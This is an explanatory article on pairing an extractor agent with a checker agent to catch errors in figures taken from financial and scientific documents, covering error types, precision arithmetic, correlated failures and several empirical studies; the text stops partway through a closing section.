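# Using a second language-model agent to check figures extracted by the first

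## What an extractor and a checker do, and when a check can raise precision

Companies and researchers use large language models, neural networks that generate text in response to text, to extract figures from documents, such as revenue from annual reports, reaction yields from chemistry papers, and patient numbers from clinical trials. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to which listed companies report, alone receives more than 230,000 filings a year (Kulkarni and Kulkarni, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, 2026). Models make mistakes, and rereading every source by hand would use up the time the models save, so some systems add a second agent to look for the mistakes.

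The extractor and the checker are both agents, meaning language models with instructions and a task. The extractor reads a source and returns figures from it. The checker judges, re-derives or corrects those figures. Each agent runs on a base model, the trained network that does the reading, and the two may share one. Data-entry offices relied on the same idea when two clerks typed the same form, so that an error survived only if it got past both. How well this works with language models depends on how often the extractor is wrong, how many of its errors the checker misses, and how often the checker objects to a correct figure.

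### One revenue figure and the ways to get it wrong

An imaginary company's annual report gives revenue of 4,812 for 2025, in a table headed "in millions of dollars". The next column gives 4,537 for 2024. Two rows above split the 2025 total into 3,120 from products and 1,692 from services, and a later page gives 1,264 for the fourth quarter. The correct figure for 2025 revenue is $4,812 million, but an extractor can get it wrong in several ways.

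| Error | What the extractor returns | Does the number appear in the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | $4,872 million | No |
| Wrong period | $4,537 million (2024) or $1,264 million (one quarter) | Yes |
| Wrong unit or scale | $4,812, or $4,812 thousand | The digits do |
| Wrong row | $3,120 million (products only) | Yes |
| Invented value | $5,100 million | No |
| Wrong calculation | Growth of 5.7% where 6.1% is right, from dividing the rise by the 2025 figure | Only the inputs do |
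| Omission | Nothing | There is no number to look for |

In a scientific paper the counterpart of the wrong row is the wrong experiment: a real yield that belongs to the neighbouring reaction.

Kulkarni and Kulkarni give some idea of how common each error is. They ran extraction systems over 10,000 SEC filings for 25 fields, including total revenue, and sorted 500 errors by hand. Among the 125 errors from their simplest system, a fixed chain of agents, 28.4% came from failing to link data across tables, 18.2% from confusing a year with a quarter, and 14.7% from unit or scale. Another 8.1% involved restated figures, which a company has revised since first publishing them. Invented values made up 4.9%, or about six cases. The fields also include board sizes and executive pay, so these shares do not describe revenue alone. Still, they suggest that a wrong figure is usually a real number from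 the wrong place, so a checker that only confirms the number appears in the document will pass it.

*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about SEC filings, sorts errors into similar categories. It also has categories for answers about the wrong company and for correct inputs used in the wrong formula. A checker that verifies each input but doesn't return to the question can miss both kinds of error.

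### Four ways to check

In an open check, the checker receives the document and the extractor's answer, $4,812 million, and judges whether the document supports it. In a blind check, the checker receives the document and the question but not the answer. It finds the revenue itself, and the extractor's figure passes if the two match or is flagged if they differ. An open check takes less work because the checker can go straight to the number, but the checker also sees a plausible answer before reading the document.

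Reconciling two extractions is like a blind check, except that neither reading has priority. When the two readings differ, a person, a third agent or a fixed rule picks the value.

A check by code tests relations that must hold among the figures, without any reading. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors planted in financial statements, includes two such relations, that components must sum to their subtotal and that the difference between two years must equal the stated change. For the imaginary company, 3,120 plus 1,692 is 4,812, so the misread 4,872 fails. If an extractor takes every figure from the 2024 column by mistake, the figures still pass, because last year's figures add up too.

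Real systems combine these methods. The checker in Kulkarni and Kulkarni's self-correcting system tests formats and identities, such as total assets equalling liabilities plus equity, and searches the source text for evidence supporting each value.

The extractor and checker can be less separate than the word "agents" suggests. Kulkarni and Kulkarni build each agent in their fixed chain as a single call to a language model, with a prompt written for its role. The same base model can extract values with one prompt and look for faults with another. The calls then differ in their prompts and in their context, meaning the text that the model receives along with the prompt. A fresh context keeps the extractor's reasoning out of the checker's input, but it cannot remove a tendency in the network itself, such as assuming that the leftmost column shows the current year.

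### Measuring an extractor and a checker

Scoring compares the extracted figures with a reference standard, a set of answers usually made by people. Precision is the share of returned figures that are right. Recall is the share of wanted figures that the extractor returned correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it lies closer to the lower one. An extractor that returns 90 of 100 wanted figures, 81 of them right, has a precision of 90%, a recall of 81% and an F1 of 85.3%.

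What counts as "right" is also a choice. Kulkarni and Kulkarni accept any number within 2% of the reference. Under that rule, the misread $4,872 million, which is 1.2% too high, counts as correct.

A checker needs two measures of its own. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong figures that it passes. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of right figures that it flags as wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't separate these two kinds of error. If 95% of the figures are right, a checker that passes every figure is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

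Papers differ in the names and denominators they use for these rates. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the same two quantities the false positive rate and the false negative rate. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a study of models that write logic programs, instead uses "false-accept rate" to mean the share of *passed* outputs that are wrong. The two definitions can give very different values, as the next example shows.

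### What the check does to precision

Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 figures, of which 50 are wrong, so that its error rate e is 5%. The checker flags 2% of the right figures, so 931 of the 950 right ones pass. If its false acceptance rate is 20%, then 10 of the 50 wrong ones pass as well. That leaves 941 accepted figures, and 98.9% of them are right. In general:

precision of accepted figures = (1 − e)(1 − r) / ((1 − e)(1 − r) + e·a)

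*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average a of 71% for models judging their own answers about medical images. At that value, 35 or 36 wrong figures pass and precision is 96.3%. The checker still helps, but it removes fewer than a third of the errors.

The formula is easier to read as odds. Before the check, the odds that a figure is right are 19 to 1. The check multiplies them by (1 − r)/a. With a at 20%, the factor is 4.9 and the odds become 93 to 1. With a at 71%, the factor is 1.4 and the odds become 26 to 1. Precision therefore rises whenever the checker is more likely to accept a right figure than a wrong one, which is an easy condition to meet. The size of the rise depends almost entirely on the false acceptance rate, a. With a at 20%, cutting r from 2% to zero would raise the factor only from 4.9 to 5, while halving a would double it.

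"False-accept rate" can mean either the share of wrong figures that the checker accepts or the share of accepted figures that are wrong. For the better checker, the first is 20% and the second is 1.1% (10 of 941). Someone who reads 1.1% as the chance that the checker accepts a wrong figure underestimates that chance by a factor of almost twenty.

Dropping the flagged figures lowers recall. If the 1,000 figures were all that the extractor should have found, recall falls from 95.0% to 93.1% with either checker. F1 rises from 95.0% to 95.9% when a is 20% and falls to 94.7% when a is 71%, so an experiment that reports only F1 can show a loss even though precision rose. This kind of filter can't raise recall, because it never receives the figures the extractor omitted. Finding those requires a second pass through the source, using the list of wanted fields rather than the list of returned ones.

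Lu and colleagues use the same arithmetic to define verifier gain, the precision of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the model that produced them. In the example, it is 3.9 points for the better checker and 1.3 for the worse one. Verifier gain also approximates the improvement in accuracy when a system retries until the checker accepts an answer. They tested this on 144 pairings of models, with up to ten attempts per problem, and the predicted and observed gains agreed more closely as the number of attempts grew. Their tasks were mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, not figure extraction. Retrying also works only if a new attempt might be correct, so it would not help an extractor that reads the wrong column every time.

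### When correcting the flagged figures raises accuracy

If the extractor improves to only 10 wrong figures in 1,000, the same checker (a = 20%, r = 2%) flags 8 wrong figures and about 20 right ones. Fewer than one flag in three now points to a real mistake, compared with two in three when there were 50 errors. Right figures now outnumber wrong ones by so much that even a small false rejection rate produces more flags than the errors do.

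If a person looks at the 28 flagged figures, no harm follows and the person finds 8 errors. If the system replaces flagged figures automatically, the outcome depends on the quality of the replacements. Let c be the chance that a flagged wrong figure becomes right, and d the chance that a flagged right figure becomes wrong. Correction raises accuracy only if it repairs more than it breaks:

e(1 − a)c > (1 − e)r·d

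If c = 50% and d = 30%, and 50 of 1,000 extracted figures are wrong, the system corrects 20 and introduces about 6 new errors. If only 10 are wrong, it corrects 4 and still introduces about 6, so accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.8%. With this checker, automatic correction lowers accuracy when the extractor is already right more than 98.5% of the time.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the general version in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They write CL for the share of right answers that stay right after a round of correction, and CS for the share of wrong answers that become right. Accuracy after the round is then Acc·CL + (1 − Acc)·CS, which exceeds the old accuracy only if (1 − Acc)·CS > Acc·(1 − CL). If CL and CS stay constant, repeated rounds pull accuracy toward CS/(1 − CL + CS), so correction helps an extractor that starts below that value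 and lowers the accuracy of one that starts above it. The predicted curves fitted well in experiments where eight models each reconsidered their own answers over five rounds, on eight sets of questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The formula also applies to any other checker, but CL and CS have to be measured on the figures in question.

### Two agents wrong on the same figure

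For a blind check or a reconciliation, the number that matters is how often both agents are wrong on the same figure. If each has error rate e and their errors are independent, that chance is e², or 0.25% at e = 5%. Independence is the favourable case. Let φ be the error correlation: the ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists with a one for every figure an agent got wrong and a zero for every figure it got right. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both agents fail on exactly the same figures. The chance that both are wrong is then

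e² + φe(1 − e)

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors when checking product descriptions, and found φ = 0.34 for models from different families and φ = 0.53 for models from the same family. If each model has an error rate of e = 5%, the chance that both are wrong is 1.9% for different families and 2.8% for the same family, roughly 7 to 11 times the chance if their errors were independent.

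Comparing two extractors' answers misses an error only when both return the same wrong number. If one returns the 2024 revenue, 4,537, and the other returns product revenue, 3,120, both are wrong, but the comparison still flags the figure. The chance of a match probably depends heavily on the kind of error. An agent that reads the wrong period or row has few numbers to choose from, so two agents that both make this mistake can easily return the same one, whereas two invented values would match only by accident.

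The table below shows the calculation for two extractors that are each wrong 5% of the time. A figure passes if their answers match.

| Error correlation φ | Both wrong, per 1,000 figures | Chance the second is wrong where the first is | Precision of matching figures if all joint errors match | Precision if half of them match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.34 | 18.7 | 37% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
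| 0.53 | 27.7 | 55% | 97.1% | 98.5% |

Even in the worst row, comparing two extractors gives higher precision than the 95% of a single extractor. But correlated extractors disagree less often. If the two extractors always give the same wrong figure when both are wrong, independent extractors differ on 95 of the 1,000 figures, and extractors with φ = 0.53 differ on 45. An operator who judges the pairs by their disagreement rate would think the correlated pair is better, although it lets through eleven times as many errors.

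### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all versions run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. With two versions, the outputs are compared, much as in a blind check. Swedish State Railways ran two signal-control programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Engineers justified such designs by assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

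Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, a decision procedure for launching an anti-missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and was then run on one million more. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of these inputs, including six that never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

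About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and all the shared faults they had examined by then appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson judged that both faults arose in parts of the problem where people tend to make mistakes, and not from the specification.

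Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs written separately do not fail independently because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, θ² exceeds the square of the average θ by the variance of θ, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, where the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

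The variance of θ equals the term φe(1 − e) in the formula for joint errors, so two extractors' errors can be correlated even if the extractors don't share a base model. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 figures are easy, with a 1% chance of error, and the other 100 are in a confusing table, with a 41% chance. The average error rate is 5%. Two extractors with nothing in common except the document would both be wrong on about 17 figures, compared with 2.5 if all figures were equally hard. This gives φ = 0.30, close to what Scarinci and colleagues measured across families. A shared base model can add to this correlation, but switching to another model cannot remove the part that comes from the document.

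Eckhardt and Lee also distinguished between program versions that fail on the same input with different outputs and those that fail with identical outputs. They counted both as failures because they had flight control in mind and assumed that nothing could safely take over when the programs disagreed. Disagreement is less serious in figure extraction, because a person can review a disputed revenue figure later.

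Supporters of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's result, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that the method's reliability may be lower than it would be if the versions failed independently. Their result applied to one program and did not mean that the method never works.

Forty years later, the finding has held up with language models writing the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents running on 23 models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared across programming languages and vendors, was computing the circle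 through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting among three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, though much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, and a majority vote cannot produce the right answer when most of the programs are wrong.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain when all the programs came from the same model.

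## Financial documents: three tests of an added checker

Three studies measured accuracy on financial documents with and without a checking agent, and their results differ. Kulkarni and Kulkarni found a clear gain across 10,000 SEC filings. In a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Archival Research with Agentic AI*, Molnár (2026) found no detectable change on another kind of filing. In *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering*, Tan, Seng and colleagues (2025) found that with a critic agent, answers about company reports were roughly as accurate as without one, or slightly less so.

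### A checking loop on 10,000 filings

Kulkarni and Kulkarni compared four arrangements of agents. In the first, a fixed chain, agents work one after another and each receives everything the earlier ones produced. In the second, a parallel arrangement, separate extractors handle financial metrics, governance and executive pay at the same time, and another agent merges their results. In the third, a supervisor agent assigns fields to workers and sends a field back if the worker's confidence score is below 0.85. The fourth is a checking loop.

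The study ran each arrangement with five models from 2024 on the full set of 4,000 annual reports, 4,000 quarterly reports and 2,000 short notices of company events. Ten of the 25 fields are financial metrics, eight describe the board and shareholder matters, and seven describe executive pay. The reference standard combines the machine-readable tags that companies file with their reports and the work of twelve annotators with accounting or analyst qualifications.

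The checking loop is an open check with correction:

1. The extractor returns a value for each field.
2. The checker tests the format of dates, currency amounts and percentages.
3. It tests the fields against each other. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, for instance, and the parts of an executive's pay must add up to the total.
4. It looks for evidence in the filing that supports each value.
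5. For each failed test it writes a critique, and a correction agent revises the value.
6. The revised values go back to the checker. After three rounds of correction, the system returns the value with the highest confidence and marks it as doubtful.

The loop had the highest F1 with every model. The last column below shows the share of the chain's errors that the loop eliminated, using 1 − F1 as an approximate error rate.

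| Model | Fixed chain | Parallel | Supervisor | Checking loop | Errors removed by the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.943 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.936 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.907 | 0.919 | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.834 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.878 | 27% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.851 | 21% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the loop cost $0.430 per document, 2.3 times as much as the chain, and the median time rose from 39 to 74 seconds. The share of filings with all 25 fields right rose from 64.8% to 75.8%. If errors fell evenly across filings, an F1 of 0.903 would leave only about 8% of filings without an error, so a minority of difficult filings must contain most of the mistakes.

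The gain also requires time for the corrections. On a fixed cluster of eight machines, the loop's F1 fell from 0.943 at 1,000 documents a day to 0.871 at 100,000, below the chain's 0.886 at that volume. Kulkarni and Kulkarni explain that queues built up and time limits cut the corrections short.

They report only F1 for the fields, not precision or recall, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing wrong values and how much from filling in missing ones.

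### The errors that fell and the errors that grew

Kulkarni and Kulkarni sorted 125 errors from each arrangement by type. The percentage of errors of each type is misleading on its own, because the loop makes fewer errors in total and any type it fails to remove takes up a larger share. The table below shows each share multiplied by the total error rate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about 97 per 1,000 fields for the chain and 57 for the loop.

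| Type of error | Fixed chain, per 1,000 fields | Checking loop, per 1,000 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to link data across tables | 28 | 5 |
| Year confused with quarter | 18 | 4 |
| Unit or scale | 14 | 2 |
| Annual report confused with proxy statement | 9 | 3 |
| Restated figure | 8 | 4 |
| Misread vesting terms in executive pay | 7 | 5 |
| Text cut off by the context limit | 6 | 2 |
| Invented value | 5 | 1 |
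| Failed coordination between agents | 0 | 8 |
| Ambiguous disclosure | 3 | 22 |

Unit errors fall by more than four-fifths and period errors by about four-fifths. The fall in period errors is more surprising, because a figure from the wrong quarter has the right format and appears in the filing. The checker must have done more than confirm that the number was present, perhaps by reading its column heading.

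Errors grow about sevenfold on ambiguous disclosures, which are passages that support more than one reading. According to Kulkarni and Kulkarni, the loop can switch between readings from one round to the next and settle on the less likely one. The loop removes an estimated 68 errors per 1,000 fields but adds about 28, for a net reduction of about 40. A system that stopped after the first correction, or sent ambiguous passages to a person, might keep more of the benefit.

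These figures are rough. Each of the 125 errors is 0.8% of the total, but many of the published percentages are not multiples of 0.8%, so they cannot be exact shares. Kulkarni and Kulkarni also say there are twelve types of failure but list only ten, which already add up to 100%.

### How much of the gain came from trying again

The loop checks the values and makes further attempts at some of them, while the chain does neither. A second attempt can be right even if the critique contributed nothing, so comparing the loop with the chain doesn't measure the effect of the checker alone.

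The supervisor arrangement gives a rough idea of how much the extra attempts help. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no retries, its F1 was 0.908, barely above the chain's. Allowing one retry raised this to 0.929, with a retry rate of 14.2%. A retry without any of the loop's checks therefore added 0.021, about half of the loop's 0.040 lead over the chain. The retry raised the cost per document only from $0.214 to $0.261. Giving the retries to a more capable model brought F1 to 0.931.

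Even this is not a pure retry, because the worker's confidence score, a weak form of self-check, decides which fields get another attempt. Kulkarni and Kulkarni did not test a version of the loop that re-extracts the same fields without showing the critique, or one that re-extracts fields at random, and both would be needed to separate the two effects.

Some of the paper's headline claims also don't match its results. According to the paper, an optimised supervisor arrangement with caching, cheaper models for easy fields and selective retries recovers 89% of the loop's accuracy gain at 1.15 times the chain's cost. But its F1 of 0.924 recovers 0.021 of the 0.040 gain, or about 53%, and its cost of $0.148 is 0.79 times the chain's $0.187. The abstract compares the loop's F1 of 0.943 with the supervisor's 0.921, but the first figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second is for GPT-4o.

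The dollar amounts are doubtful too. At the quoted list prices, the tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) would cost about $0.48 per document for the chain and $1.07 for the loop. Both figures are about 2.5 times the stated costs, so the loop still costs about 2.2 times as much as the chain. The F1 scores, which show a consistent pattern across five models, are the most usable part of the study.

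### A small model that checked executives' names

US companies file an S-1 registration statement before they first sell shares to the public. Molnár built a system that reads the management section of each S-1 and lists the executives and directors with their titles, roles, ranks and ages. Age is the only numeric attribute, and it scored about zero in every version, probably because of a fault in the program. The thesis therefore tests a checker on names and roles, not figures. But it isolates the checking loop better than Kulkarni and Kulkarni's comparison does, because it runs each extractor with and without the loop.

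The extractor either does everything in one pass or first lists the people and then labels their roles, and each version is tested with and without a checker. Every step uses the same small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. It runs on local hardware in a compressed form and can take in only 8,192 tokens at a time.

The checker receives the extracted list and the source text. It is prompted to look for invented names, wrong ages and omitted officers, and to ignore differences in the wording of titles. It returns a list of errors and a confidence score. If the score is below 0.85, the extractor tries again with the errors added to its prompt, up to three times. Molnár took the 0.85 threshold from Kulkarni and Kulkarni without recalibrating it.

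On the 110 companies for which all four versions produced output, the average results were:

| Extractor | F1 without checker | F1 with checker | Change (95% interval) | Tokens with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.589 | 0.603 | +0.014 (−0.008 to +0.039) | 3.8 times as many |
| Two steps | 0.615 | 0.609 | −0.006 (−0.026 to +0.015) | 2.7 times as many |

Both intervals include zero. The interval for the one-pass extractor reaches +0.039, so the thesis's results do not rule out a gain almost as large as the one on SEC filings above. They do rule out a gain of that size for the two-step extractor.

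The checker's score fell below the threshold in 64% of checks for the one-pass extractor and 76% for the two-step extractor. Yet F1 was the same with and without the checker for 92 of 110 companies in the one-pass version and 88 in the two-step version.

Molnár offers three causes. One is that the new attempts recovered some missed executives but also picked up people who were not executives, so precision fell as recall rose. The thesis's results contradict this. Pooled over all executives, precision rose with the checker in both versions, from 76.3% to 79.3% and from 76.4% to 77.1%. Recall rose slightly for the one-pass extractor and fell slightly for the two-step one.

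Another proposed cause is that the confidence score carried little information. Between 16% and 22% of the scores were exactly 0.85, the lowest passing score, and Molnár suggests that the model defaulted to this value when it was uncertain. This is plausible but hard to test, because the thesis evaluates only the final output, not how often the checker passed wrong entries or rejected right ones.

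Molnár also cites earlier evidence that models often fail to correct themselves without outside feedback, and adds that a 7B model may be too weak for the job. Because the thesis covers only one model size, it can't show at what size checking would begin to help.

Recall also stayed near 50% in every version. The reference standard includes executives named elsewhere in the filing, but the extractor and the checker both saw only the management section, so the checker could not detect people missing from its input. A revenue checker given the wrong pages of an annual report would have the same problem.

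Splitting the extraction into two steps helped more than adding a checker. The one-pass extractor produced nothing for 27 of 137 companies, mainly because its long prompt and the filing together exceeded the context limit. The two-step extractor produced output for all of them. With those failures scored as zero, the split raised F1 by 0.159 without a checker and used about three times the tokens.

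### Critics and a calculator for numerical questions

Tan and colleagues, at American Express, tested agents on questions that require finding numbers in tables and text and then calculating with them. They used 717 questions from TAT-QA and 883 from FinQA, two question sets based on company reports. In each experiment, all the agents ran on the same model, either Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo.

The analyst answers the question step by step. The critic writes a critique of the answer, and the analyst answers again after reading it. The improved critic first decides whether to keep the answer, and is told to keep it if very confident. The analyst sees both versions and chooses between them only if the critic changes the answer. The calculator agent copies the equations from the analyst's answer, runs them in Python and returns the correct results to the analyst.

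| Agents | TAT-QA, Llama 3 70B | TAT-QA, GPT-4 Turbo | FinQA, Llama 3 70B | FinQA, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 72.8% | 84.4% | 63.8% | 74.0% |
| With critic | 71.3% | 84.3% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| With improved critic | 72.8% | 85.8% | 65.4% | 72.7% |
| With calculator | 83.4% | 90.2% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| With critic and calculator | 79.7% | 84.0% | 67.6% | 71.3% |
| With improved critic and calculator | 81.3% | 91.1% | 70.2% | 74.3% |

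The ordinary critic lowered accuracy in three of the four columns and raised it by 0.3 points in the other. These differences are small, since one percentage point is only seven questions in TAT-QA and nine in FinQA. But placing the critic before the calculator lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 6.2 points in every column, which is harder to attribute to chance. The improved critic did somewhat better, with changes between −1.3 and +1.6 points.

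The calculator raised accuracy by 1 to 10.6 points. Most of the gain came from better arithmetic. With Llama 3 70B on TAT-QA, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 79.7% on questions whose answers have decimals, but only from 86.9% to 87.9% on questions with whole-number answers. The calculator recomputes the analyst's equations with whatever numbers they contain, so it would not correct a revenue figure taken from the wrong row. An analyst that wrote a Python program, with no second agent, sometimes did as well or better, scoring 92.1% with GPT-4 Turbo on TAT-QA.

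In one example, the critic leads the analyst to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A table lists deferred compensation assets, deferred tax assets and "Other assets", followed by a row for "Total other assets". The question asks for the change in other assets from 2018 to 2019. The analyst subtracts $9,521 thousand from $18,111 thousand and gets $8,590 thousand. The critic objects that the question means the total, and the analyst changes its answer to $29,215 thousand. Both rows exist and both subtractions are correct, so checking the numbers and the arithmetic would not show which row the question means. The ambiguous disclosures in SEC filings pose a similar problem.

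### A critic with the answer key

Fatemi and Hu (2024), in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering with a Multi-Agent Reflection Framework*, had earlier reported that adding a critic improved results on the same question sets by an average of 15% for Llama 3 8B and 5% for Llama 3 70B. Tan and colleagues reused their critic's prompts and one of their models but found no improvement.

To save computing, Fatemi and Hu ran the critic only on questions that the first agent got wrong. They then added the answers corrected through the critic's feedback to the first agent's correct answers. This design uses the answer key to decide when to call the critic, so the critic can't turn a right answer wrong. Suppose that, over 100 questions, a critic would turn five wrong answers right and five right answers wrong. Using it on every question would leave the score unchanged, but using it only on the wrong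 answers would appear to add five points. Any second attempt could look helpful under this scoring, even one that ignored the critique.

When Tan and colleagues ran the critic on every question, it changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, with both models and on both collections. This explains well why the critic produced no overall gain. The two studies also used different portions of the question sets, so their scores are not directly comparable.

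The improved critic needs no answer key because it relies on the model's own confidence, which is somewhat informative. On FinQA, Llama 3 70B's answers were right 69.8% of the time when it was confident and 37.9% when it was not. But the models were confident about most answers, including roughly 65% to 85% of the wrong ones, based on the published rates.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

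*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already found the same flaw in research on general reasoning. The paper studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without a tool, another source or an answer key. This is close to using a critic or checker that has the same base model as the extractor and only the document to check against.

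"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" repeated earlier self-correction experiments with and without the answer key. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 initially answered 75.9% correctly. Self-correction raised this to 84.3% when the key was used to stop the process at a correct answer. Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds.

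Huang and colleagues also noticed that some review prompts contained instructions missing from the first prompt. In one writing task, a model had to use a given list of words. When the first prompt stated this requirement clearly, the model scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. A financial checker can benefit from the same difference in prompts. If its prompt warns about thousands and millions and the extractor's does not, moving the warning into the extractor's prompt might produce part of the gain.

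Newer models do better than this history suggests, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on logic puzzles, reasoning problems, expert exam questions and word games. Self-correction improved the results on every task when pooled across the models. It helped most on a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, removing about two-thirds of the errors on average. On that puzzle, it changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on the reasoning and exam questions.

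Revision looks less useful for reading tasks than for mathematics. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured revisions by 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and for 10 of 28 on mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on mathematics even though revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. Like figure extraction, BoolQ requires the model to find the answer in a given text, though it doesn't ask for figures.

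In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on financial documents. They broke each answer into the facts it should contain, including what each number refers to. In one of their examples, a draft swaps two values between columns. A model given a general instruction to verify and revise confirms that both numbers appear in the filing but doesn't correct the swap.

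Across three collections of questions, that general check recovered on average 8.1% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 6.7% of the right ones. Guo and colleagues use a break-even rule equivalent to Yang and colleagues'. At these rates, the check improves accuracy only if more than about 45% of the facts are missing or wrong in the first draft. It lowered accuracy on FinQA.

Their own method first estimates whether a draft needs repair, then tells the model which relation to check and where, and restricts what it may change. It corrected 14.6% of wrong drafts and damaged 2.1% of correct ones, so it breaks even when about 13% of drafts are wrong. In their tests, most of the improvement came from pointing to the evidence and limiting the edit. The method needs labelled examples for each model and type of document. An office that extracts the same fields every quarter could reasonably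 build up such a set.

### Retrying until the answer passes

Outside finance too, gains that seem to come from criticism can come from extra attempts. Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.7% with a single answer to 83.2% with a debate using six responses. A vote, which takes the most common of six independent answers, reached 85.3%. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. None of the three financial studies compares its checker with a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

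Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested retries on 1,000 questions about figures in SEC filings. Ten small models each had to give a value, a page and a word-for-word quotation containing the value. A program, not a second model, checked that the model had been shown the page, that the page contained the quotation and that the quotation contained the value. If an answer failed a check, the model was told which one and tried once more.

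Accuracy rose for every model, by 0.1 to 3.9 points. But the number of wrong values that passed all the tests did not fall for any model, and it rose significantly for four. Microsoft's Phi-4 retried 177 answers, which produced 31 more correct answers and 16 more wrong values that passed. Among answerable questions, about a third of the answers that newly passed were wrong, compared with 23% of those that passed at the first attempt.

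A retry can satisfy such a check without correcting the mistake, because the model can find a line that contains its wrong value. Other wrong values pass at the first attempt and never trigger a retry. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit and 30% came from another period or column of the correct line. Both kinds pass because the quotation is genuine and contains the digits.

Letting the extractor reason at length before answering often worked better than check and retry. Five of Nandula's ten models can do this. When they did, all five returned fewer wrong values that passed, and four became more accurate. GLM-4.6V-Flash, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, rose from 70.9% to 82.3%, compared with 73.0% under check and retry. Reasoning used 8 to 67 times as many tokens, so this comparison was not at equal compute either.

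*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical model of multi-agent systems, separates detection from repair. A checker followed by a retry lowers the error rate by

q(1 − ρ) · e · (1 − e_r)

where q is the share of errors the checker would catch if it had no blind spots in common with the extractor, ρ measures the blind spots they do share, e is the extractor's error rate, and e_r is the chance that the retry fails too. Take an extractor that is wrong 10% of the time. Catching half of its errors and repairing half of those lowers the error rate by 2.5 points. So does catching every error and repairing a quarter of them. A gain in accuracy alone can't distinguish a good checker from a good retry, and the formula also leaves out right answers that a false alarm spoils.

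### Why the results differ

The studies differ in both the size and the direction of the effect. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Kulkarni and Kulkarni's loop reduced errors by a net 41%, so it must have repaired at least that share. The general check that Guo and colleagues tested repaired 8.1% of errors.

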